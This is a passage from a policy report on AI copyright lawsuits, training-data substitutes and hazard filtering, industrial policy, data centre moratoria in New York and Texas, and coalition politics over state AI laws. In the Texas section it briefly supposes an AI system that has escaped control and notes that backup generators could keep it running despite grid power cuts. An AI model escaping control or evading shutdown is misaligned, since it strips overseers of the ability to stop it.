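| 10.8 million works at $150,000 | $1.62 trillion | 223% | More than 20 times |

The damages in the last row would bankrupt OpenAI, but they are very unlikely. The publishers would have to defeat the fair use defence and prove that every infringement was deliberate, and the court would have to award the maximum for each one. The law also counts a compilation as a single work, so a court might count some groups of articles only once. If training is fair use, OpenAI owes nothing for it. The middle rows are more realistic, and even $8.1 billion would matter to one company.

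These payments are also for past copying. A developer that pirated books pays once, keeps the models it trained on them, and can train its next model on copies it has bought.

### Could a court destroy a model?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* (2024) reports that, besides money, some plaintiffs want developers to remove their works from training data and to destroy or retrain the models. American copyright law lets a judge ban further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies.

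Most safety laws are weak on models that a company uses only internally. A judge could still order such a model destroyed for copyright infringement, because the infringement happens when the developer copies the text, before training starts. But copyright owners first have to find out what is in the training data, which is difficult when nobody outside the company has used the model.

A judge is unlikely to impose such a ban on a leading American developer. Even after finding infringement, courts have to consider whether money would be enough to compensate the copyright holder and what the public would lose from a ban. In March 2025, a California judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics during their lawsuit, because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. The Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but not its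 models.

The US government would probably oppose such an order too. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told the New York court that training is fair use. It wrote that AI would be "critical for U.S. national security capabilities", as quoted by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*. Axios reports that the filing surprised key agencies. The law professor Matthew Sag calls the filing a huge victory for the industry but adds that the judge is free to ignore it (Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). The filing used national security as an argument for letting developers train freely, although in June the same government had taken Anthropic's newest models away from the public on national security grounds.

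If a judge ordered a developer to destroy a frontier model, the company could retrain it without the disputed works, which might take months. In the leader-and-follower model, that would delay one laboratory, and its closest American competitor would probably reach the next capability soon afterwards. An order against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded would have even less effect.

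### Substitutes for copyrighted text

Developers have several ways to manage without free use of other people's books and articles.

OpenAI and others pay some newspapers and publishers for licensed access. Meta tried to license books but gave up when it proved harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Anthropic sent one or two emails to major publishers in 2024 and let the conversations lapse. Sag argues that licensing works for concentrated, valuable collections such as Reddit's, but not for the trillions of tokens that a frontier model needs, because too many people hold the rights.

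Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. The Bartz ruling makes this approach attractive. Assuming each book costs $20 to buy and scan, which is a guess, seven million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement.

Developers can train a model on **synthetic data**, which is text written by other models. Microsoft used it for most of the training data of Phi-4, a small model released in 2024. But the model that writes the text has usually learned from copyrighted works itself, so the legal problem may only shift to that model.

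A model can improve by trial and error, attempting a mathematics problem or writing a program many times while software checks the results and rewards what works. DeepSeek used this method to develop R1's reasoning. The method still needs an initial model that has learned from text, but the further improvement comes from computing rather than from more books.

The last method matters most for catastrophic risk. A computer can check whether an attack on a piece of software succeeds, so a model can get better at hacking by practicing. A ruling that made text more expensive might even lead developers to invest more in this kind of training.

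Books help make models more capable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic considered them the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, and valued them above all for their good writing. Without books, Anthropic could have paid writers and engineers to produce good examples, and used more electricity for further training. Copyright therefore raises the cost of building a model that writes well, but does much less to limit a model that codes well.

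### Small, open and foreign developers

Legal costs can put a small company out of business before any court rules. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The appeal ruling came five years later. A start-up would also struggle to buy half a million books, which would cost $10 million at $20 each, or to pay for the licences that large companies can afford. Like the GDPR, copyright therefore favours the companies that build the most capable models.

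Developers of open-weight models earn little or nothing from people who run the models on their own computers, so they have less revenue to pay copyright owners. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, publishing a model's parameters could also count as distributing copies of every work it has memorised. This might discourage Western companies from releasing open-weight models, which would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would not deter developers with nothing to lose in a European or American court.

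Copyright law also discourages companies from revealing what they trained on, since a published list of sources is evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic gave the Bartz plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back. This secrecy is bad for safety because it keeps outside researchers from checking whether a developer has removed hazardous material from the training data.

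Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, list Japan, Singapore and Israel as countries with looser copyright rules where American developers might move. The Getty case shows why moving training abroad could help them, since Getty could not pursue its training claim in London without showing that the training happened there. So far, American rulings on chatbots have given developers little reason to leave.

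### Does copyright hand the lead to China?

Developers and their supporters often argue that copyright will let China win the AI race. *Can Copyright Survive AI?* (González Salmerón, 2025) reports that OpenAI has said restrictive laws would in effect give China control over the technology's future. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told the New York court that compulsory licensing would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage". Ross made a similar argument in its appeal but lost. In March 2026 it told the appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (*Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

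As written, China's rules are not especially loose. Hwang and Levine explain that China's 2023 rules for public AI services require developers to respect intellectual property, but exempt research and models not available to the Chinese public. Enforcement appears weak, though. DeepSeek openly cited Anna's Archive, which includes pirated books, as a source for one of its models.

But Meta used Anna's Archive too. It has argued in court that BitTorrent was the only way to get the collection in bulk, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. American developers have therefore trained on much the same pirated books as their Chinese rivals, and have later paid for some of them.

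Copyright payments so far are too small to change the AI race with China. By the method Alexander used for safety laws, losing 0.2 percent of American compute would shorten the US lead by less than a day. Losing 6 percent, the top of the range for the Bartz settlement as a share of GPT-6's training cost, would shorten it by 10 to 20 days.

The claim about China is a reasonable objection to a rule that developers must license everything they train on, but a poor one to making companies pay for pirated books. If Sag is right that nobody can license text on that scale, American developers could not comply with such a rule, while Chinese developers could ignore it at home. Chinese developers would still face lawsuits when selling in America or Europe, but people there could download an open-weight model even if its developer had no money there to seize. Congress would probably step in before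 the rule stopped American AI development.

### Removing text because it is dangerous

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* wrote thrillers and narrative non-fiction, including a book on cancer immunotherapy. Removing those books from Claude's training data would not make it any worse at finding software flaws. Much of the code and scientific literature from which a model could learn hacking or virology is free to use. Academic publishers that own the rest can sell a licence, and some already have.

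Copyright also protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it. If a publisher refused to license a paper on how a virus spreads, a developer could lawfully pay a biologist to explain the same findings in new words. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told an interviewer that copyright "was not built" to guard against dangerous content, as González Salmerón reports. The alliance with artists that some safety advocates propose would therefore probably raise developers' costs without making their models less dangerous.

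O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data by hazard instead of copyright status, removing text related to biological threats before training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a small AI classifier to choose which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

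The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, which is especially useful for open-weight models. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

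Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that hacking ability is harder to filter out. According to The Next Web's figures, removing material on cyberattacks erased only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor on a hacking test, and the model still scored 81 percent. A likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

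The results come from different models and tests, so they cannot show exactly how much harder it is to filter out hacking than biology. But they suggest that a legal duty to filter would work best on biology, for models whose parameters the developer plans to publish. Developers can already do this. When Anthropic cleaned its training data, it could delete any book or category of books, and the same step could remove a collection of virology papers.

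## Does industrial policy speed AI up or hold it back?

Industrial policy is public action to build or protect a country's own industry. Governments use it to speed AI up through subsidies, faster permits and state investment. They also slow AI down, mostly as a side effect, through tariffs, visa limits and pauses on data centres. So far neither kind of policy seems to have changed total AI computing much. American cloud companies are spending roughly $725 billion this year, far more than any public programme, and a company that cannot build in one state can often build in another. The clearest exception is China, where chipmakers depend heavily on state support.

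### What public money has added in the West

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to make the United States less dependent on chips from Asia. The act set aside $39 billion for factories and created a 25 percent tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. TSMC received a $6.6 billion grant for its factories in Arizona, but it had announced the first one in 2020, before the act, and it now plans to invest $165 billion there. The grant covers 4 percent of that, though the tax credit could be worth far more.

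Without the act, more of the world's new chip factories would probably be in Asia. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that the American share of chipmaking capacity would reach 14 percent by 2032 with the act and 8 percent without it. The association's members receive the subsidies. The figures cover chips of every kind and show where companies build factories, not how many they build. TSMC could have made most of the same AI chips in Taiwan, so the act probably does less to speed up AI in peacetime than to keep American development going if a war cuts off Taiwan.

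In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already awarded to the company, so the deal gave the government shares but added little chipmaking capacity. Intel also makes few of the chips used to train frontier models.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for faster permits for data centres. An executive order issued the same day sped up federal environmental reviews for sites that need more than 100 megawatts and opened federal land to developers. But most data centres are on private land and depend on state permits and local utilities, which the order does not control. Nobody appears to have counted how many sites opened sooner because of the order.

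Stargate, a computing project led by OpenAI, was announced at the White House in January 2025, but the promised $500 billion was private money. Public money matters more in Europe. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors had not built AI sites of that size in Europe, so much of this capacity might not be built otherwise. Yet all five would hold fewer than a tenth as many chips as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

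### China's subsidies cut both ways

China set up its third national chip fund in 2024, with about $47 billion. Some local governments also cut electricity bills for data centres that run Chinese chips. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so domestic chipmakers would have sold far less without this support and the American export controls. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. Even with both, Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia.

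In the short run, Beijing's policy also slows Chinese AI. The roughly 600,000 H200s it held up in Hong Kong would nearly fill a 1-gigawatt data centre. In the long run, the policy could speed Chinese AI up by freeing developers from American export controls.

### Tariffs and visas

The 25 percent tariff that the United States collects on H200s bound for China exempts chips for American data centres.

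A tariff without that exemption would have a larger effect. Suppose chips and servers make up 60 percent of a data centre's cost. A 25 percent tariff on them would then raise the total cost by 15 percent, so a developer with a fixed budget could build 13 percent less. Frontier training compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, so losing 13 percent would put a developer about five weeks behind. The tariff would affect every developer that builds in the United States but none of their Chinese rivals, so it would shorten the American lead.

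Immigration limits work more slowly. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, when the worker is abroad. A frontier laboratory that pays its best researchers millions can afford this, but universities and nonprofits will find it harder. The fee for one hire would equal 2 percent of METR's annual budget, as Alexander estimated it. The fee may therefore slow safety research outside the companies more than it slows the companies.

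Companies can also hire abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that when multinationals could not get enough H-1B visas, they hired more staff at their foreign branches, particularly in China, India and Canada.

### New York's moratorium

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The act would stop the state's environmental department for a year from issuing permits for large new data centres. It would also require environmental impact assessments, new electricity and water rates, and labour protections, according to its sponsor (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

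Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill that summer, but on 14 July she issued her own moratorium, Executive Order 62. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that her staff wanted to act quickly while she kept negotiating with the legislature. Her office also wanted to examine the bill more fully, and BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster, suggests this may be partly because the bill includes permanent measures.

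The order tells the environmental department to set aside most applications that were incomplete on the day she signed it, while another agency studies the effects of data centres. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) adds that officials must also consider a fund for grid improvements, with contributions from developers. The main differences from the bill are these:

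| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | One year | Until the study is finished, with no fixed deadline |
| Exemptions | Projects already under construction, permit renewals | Sites mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing |
| Status in early December 2026 | Waiting for the governor's decision | In force |

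Hochul expects the study to take about a year (Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The research exemption covers Empire AI, a computing consortium that serves universities (MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*). It is less clear whether a company could call a site for training frontier models "research".

ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large-Scale Data Centers* summarises the reasons for the order as energy demand, water, air quality and noise. None of these concerns what an AI system can do, and the order treats a site that trains frontier models the same as one that stores photographs.

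The bill was on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). She has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or request changes (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

How much AI computing the order holds back is uncertain. Best Law Firms counts 48 proposals in New York, with a total demand of about 12 gigawatts. The $10 billion in the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) would pay for only 0.2 gigawatts, since industry estimates put the cost of a fully equipped AI data centre at around $50 billion per gigawatt. Unless the $10 billion leaves out the chips, most of the 12 gigawatts was still far from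 construction.

### Texas and the local bans

Texas paused a larger industry three weeks later. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection, and said none could move forward until the audit was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The state's grid operator, ERCOT (2026), stopped approving new power supplies for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. It intends to finish auditing about 300 proposals by 10 December, according to Utility Dive.

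Companies had asked Texas for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90 percent of it for data centres (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The data centres' share is five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Most of these projects cannot be built soon, with or without an audit. Regulators have also let ERCOT keep processing applications in the meantime (Pillsbury, 2026).

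The capacity companies are already building is a better measure of the pause's effect. Texas has about 6.5 gigawatts under construction, roughly a fifth of the national total, according to Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding*. If these sites were due to open evenly over two years, a pause of just over four months would delay at most about 1.1 gigawatts.

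The audit may help safety in a way that Abbott did not mention. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* reports that the audit collects information on who owns each site and how the site will get its power. An audit of electricity users can show officials where the chips are, but not which models the owners train.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, also imposes duties to cut power use on sites that draw 75 megawatts or more (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). In principle, these duties could help officials cut power to a data centre running an AI system that had escaped control. But the law is meant to protect the grid, and many data centres have backup generators that could keep such a system running.

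Smaller governments have had mixed success in pausing data centres. Hill County, Texas, approved a one-year moratorium in May because it feared for its water supply and quality of life (Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026)). Developers sued, and the county soon withdrew it (Fox 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*). The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications (headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April, but legislators in at least a dozen other states have proposed their own (Casper (2026), in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

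### Tax breaks and electricity bills

Illinois and Ohio took the milder step of pausing tax incentives for new data centres. A similar incentive in Texas waives a 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and other items, and will cost the state about $3.2 billion over two years, according to Blockport's *Texas tells data centers to pay for grid upgrades*. Losing it would raise a developer's costs by a few percent, which is enough to make another state more attractive but rarely enough to cancel a project.

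Other laws are meant to keep households from paying for data centres. New Jersey passed three in July, one of which creates a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates (readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026)). Abbott has told Texas regulators to make data centres pay for grid upgrades.

These rules are unlikely to slow AI much, because electricity is a small part of its cost. A 1-gigawatt site that runs constantly uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $610 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. If the site costs $50 billion and its equipment lasts five years, construction and chips cost $10 billion a year. Raising the electricity bill by half would add only about 3 percent to the total annual cost. The rules could also speed up construction, since neighbours have less reason to oppose a data centre that does not raise their bills.

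### What limits construction

The International Energy Agency (IEA) warned in its November 2026 outlook that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030 and strain grids (Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026)). The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) concludes that grids, not chips, are the real bottleneck. But the IEA also lists shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026)), and it expects that developers will not build every planned project.

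A local ban that blocks a site with a good grid connection removes real capacity if electricity is scarce and chips are plentiful. If chips are scarce, the developer sends them to its next available site and loses little. Both are scarce now. currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines.

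These shortages also limit what subsidies can do, because when every turbine factory is fully booked, extra public money for data centres mostly raises the price of turbines. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Yet the agency has barely changed its central forecast for 2030 since the year before, because supply chains cannot keep up. It still expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, compared with 485 in 2025 (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

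Changing the rules for grid connections could also let more projects connect. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts the projects stuck in connection queues worldwide at more than 2,500 gigawatts. Better grid technology and more flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects, though the queues include renewable energy and storage as well as data centres.

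Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. On-site gas plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. So far, developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6, as currentclimatedp notes.

### One site, one year late

Suppose a county's ban delays a 1-gigawatt data centre by a year. If the 6.5 gigawatts being built in Texas are a fifth of the national total, American companies are building about 32 gigawatts, and the delayed site is 3 percent of that. The site is also about 4 percent of the power American data centres already use, assuming that they account for 45 percent of the IEA's worldwide figure and so draw 25 gigawatts on average.

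Compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, so losing 3 to 4 percent of it puts the country eight to ten days behind. The result depends on where the chips go.

| What the developer does | American capacity | Effect on American companies' compute |
|---|---|---|
| Waits a year | 3–4% lower for a year | 8–10 days behind for a year |
| Builds in another state and opens four months late | 3–4% lower for four months | 8–10 days behind for four months |
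| Builds abroad and opens four months late | 3–4% lower for as long as the site stays abroad | 8–10 days behind for four months |
| Sends the chips to other American sites at once | Unchanged | None |

The effect on one company could be larger than the national average. If the leading developer had nowhere else to train its next model, it might lose the whole year. But if its closest American rival were two months behind, the rival would reach the same capability only two months later than the leader would have. The leader would probably find another place to train. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would hold at least 500,000 chips, and a frontier training run needs only a fraction of them, so the developer could move the run to an existing site and serve fewer customers there.

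Many bans together could put American compute three to four months behind, but only if about ten such sites stayed unbuilt, with no replacements. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, enough to pay for about two fully equipped 1-gigawatt sites. The count does not show how many of these projects developers then built elsewhere.

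### Time for safety, or weaker oversight?

Delaying AI through a shortage of data centres is a poor way to give safety researchers more time, even though people who worry about catastrophic risk might welcome any delay. Safety research needs chips too, and a developer with too few has to choose between running safety experiments, serving paying customers and training its next model. Chinese developers would also keep building, so any delay would reduce the American lead.

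State safety laws apply to the developer wherever its data centres are, so a company cannot escape them by training its model in Virginia. Opponents of bans argue that data centres will move to places with weaker oversight, but this is a weak objection when the move is between American states.

A move abroad is more worrying because a foreign government could seize the chips, demand access to them or help someone steal a model's parameters, and American officials would find it harder to inspect the site. In 2025, a year before New York's moratorium, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. American bans therefore do not explain the project, but it shows that building abroad is an option.

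### Safety conditions on public support

A government that gives a company money, land or chips can set conditions. Most conditions so far protect national security rather than the public's safety from AI. Companies that accept CHIPS Act grants must agree not to significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

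The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with an order offering federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards and help evaluate the national security risks of models trained there. Trump revoked the order six months later, before any site opened.

Trump's AI Action Plan recommends one funding condition that bears directly on catastrophic risk. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with a model's help. But the plan also tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds, and in December 2025 Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Because states could lose money over their AI laws, federal funding can also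 weaken safety laws.

States have hardly used their leverage over data centres. Blockport reports that 121 facilities claim the Texas tax exemption, which will cost about $1.3 billion this year, or about $11 million per facility. That average is more than ten times the maximum fine for one violation of California's AI safety law. A state could make the exemption depend on protecting model parameters from theft, or on an outside audit of the models trained at the site, and developers that refused would lose a substantial tax break.

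## How do people who want the same law for different reasons work together?

Groups with different motives can be very effective at blocking a bill they all dislike, but they find it harder to pass a law together, because their opponents can offer some of them what they want and the rest nothing. In July 2025 children's advocates, musicians, Republican governors and AI safety groups stopped Congress from banning state AI laws. Since then the White House has offered concessions to several of these groups, but few to people worried about catastrophic risk.

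### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, proposed the best-known theory of such alliances in 1983. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* is named after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists did so on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

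Each group supplies something the other lacks. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on lobbying. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argues that neither contribution is enough alone.

The theory also predicts that bootleggers will shape the details, because they care about the exact wording, while Baptists may care most about the principle. For example, bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales in shops but not on Sunday drinking, because a drinking ban would hurt their trade. Yandle's main example is a 1977 clean air law that required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because a power station that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less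 reason to pay for cleaner coal from the west. A simple limit on emissions would have let each station choose the cheapest way to comply.

If AI follows this pattern, safety advocates will get a law with "safety" in its title, and the companies that profit from it will write the thresholds and exemptions. The state safety laws fit this pattern only partly. The companies kept the right to set their own standards, but most of the duties fall on the largest developers, so the laws do little to keep out small competitors.

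Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) adds that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations. In the fight over state AI laws, both sides needed Republican votes. Opponents of the laws talked about competition with China, and defenders talked about children and states' rights.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's bill of tax and spending cuts to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that supporters said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

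The opponents had little in common except the wish to keep state laws.

| Group | What it wanted to protect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | State laws against harmful chatbots and social media | Wrote to senators about children who had died |
| Musicians | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice | Joined a letter from more than 130 organisations |
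| State officials | Their own power to make laws | Governors, attorneys general and legislators of both parties lobbied Congress |
| AI safety groups | The states' freedom to regulate the most capable models, among other laws | Organised letters and analysed the bill's wording |
| Populist conservatives | Limits on the power of technology companies | Telephoned a wavering senator |

*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. The Markup (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.

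The AI safety groups often campaigned on their allies' reasons. Encode, one of these groups, helped organise a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. In a statement published by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, Encode's head of policy compared AI to social media and said victims had long depended on the states for protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI safety group, offered to put journalists in touch with parents who had lost children.

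The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. On 29 June she agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor. It shortened the ban to five years and was supposed to exempt laws that protect children and artists. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms take reasonable steps to protect children.

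That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work, because they did not cover a state law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is partly a response to AI voice copying, so it burdens those systems by design. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By that evening she had abandoned the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban. Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

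The coalition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the ban once he had lost, and the only senator who voted to keep it opposed the wider bill. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. Some Republicans had resisted the ban throughout, including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

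In its July analysis, Transformer called the vote a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. It guessed that a ban covering only laws on extreme risks, like California's SB 1047, would have passed. Nobody can test that guess, but Blackburn's behaviour supports it. She accepted a deal that left such laws exposed to the ban, and backed out only when she learned that it might also fail to protect children and musicians. The safety groups helped to defeat the ban by showing an ally that the deal did not protect what she cared about.

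### Offers to split the coalition

Supporters of pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws, tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In December the House majority leader said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump instead issued his order on broadband money. While he was considering it, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) pointed out that such an order would be much weaker than a statute.

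The coalition for pre-emption also combines a public cause with private interests. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) praises Trump for defending America's competitive edge, then argues that differing state rules raise companies' costs and consumers' prices.

In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that offered concessions to several groups in the opposing coalition. Steptoe reports that the framework would spare state laws on child safety, consumer protection and fraud, along with zoning laws for AI infrastructure. But it would bar states from regulating AI development, according to the National Law Review. Parents, consumer groups and people living near data centres would keep many of the laws they rely on, while the California and New York laws that require developers to manage catastrophic risk would be most at risk of being overridden.

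Axios reported that by June Blackburn was negotiating a deal with the White House to override some state AI laws in return for KOSA, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. In *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), an unnamed conservative leader called this the White House's last chance to win over part of "the populist AI revolt".

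Meta's behaviour fits Yandle's theory well. According to Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes KOSA, Meta dropped its opposition to the bill after reports that the package would include pre-emption and a bill on age checks by app stores, both of which it had lobbied for (quoted in the Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*). Parents provided the moral case for the package, and Meta apparently decided that the other parts were worth accepting new duties towards children.

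The deal soon ran into trouble. Child-safety groups disliked giving up state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The House passed its own children's package without KOSA's duty to prevent harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor of KOSA, said the legislation should not override state laws (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)). A Senate committee then advanced separate bills, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

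Safety groups have also been offered a compromise. The Obernolte-Trahan draft bill would impose duties on frontier developers and override state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework for frontier models yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too many state laws.

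A better offer might split the coalition. If Congress proposed strong rules on frontier models in exchange for overriding every other state AI law, safety groups would have a reason to abandon the parents and musicians who helped them in 2025.

In September 2026 members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, but the process was likely to be slow, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill he disliked.

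### Joining the artists

In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum proposed that people worried about AI catastrophe should pay for artists' lawsuits against AI companies. The writer argued that new laws would take a year or two and lobbyists would weaken them, while courts could enforce existing copyright law straight away. If the idea worked, similar lawsuits could follow over pollution, working conditions and unsafe products.

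A commenter defended the plan with an analogy. Suppose environmentalists want to stop a coal power station because of its carbon emissions, and local people oppose it because it would spoil their view. Moving the station would satisfy the local people but leave its emissions unchanged. The commenter argued that the environmentalists should still support the local people's lawsuits, because delays and bad publicity might stop the project altogether, new sites are hard to find, and the local people would do most of the work.

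The analogy depends on new sites being scarce. AI developers who lose access to one source of text have had little trouble finding others.

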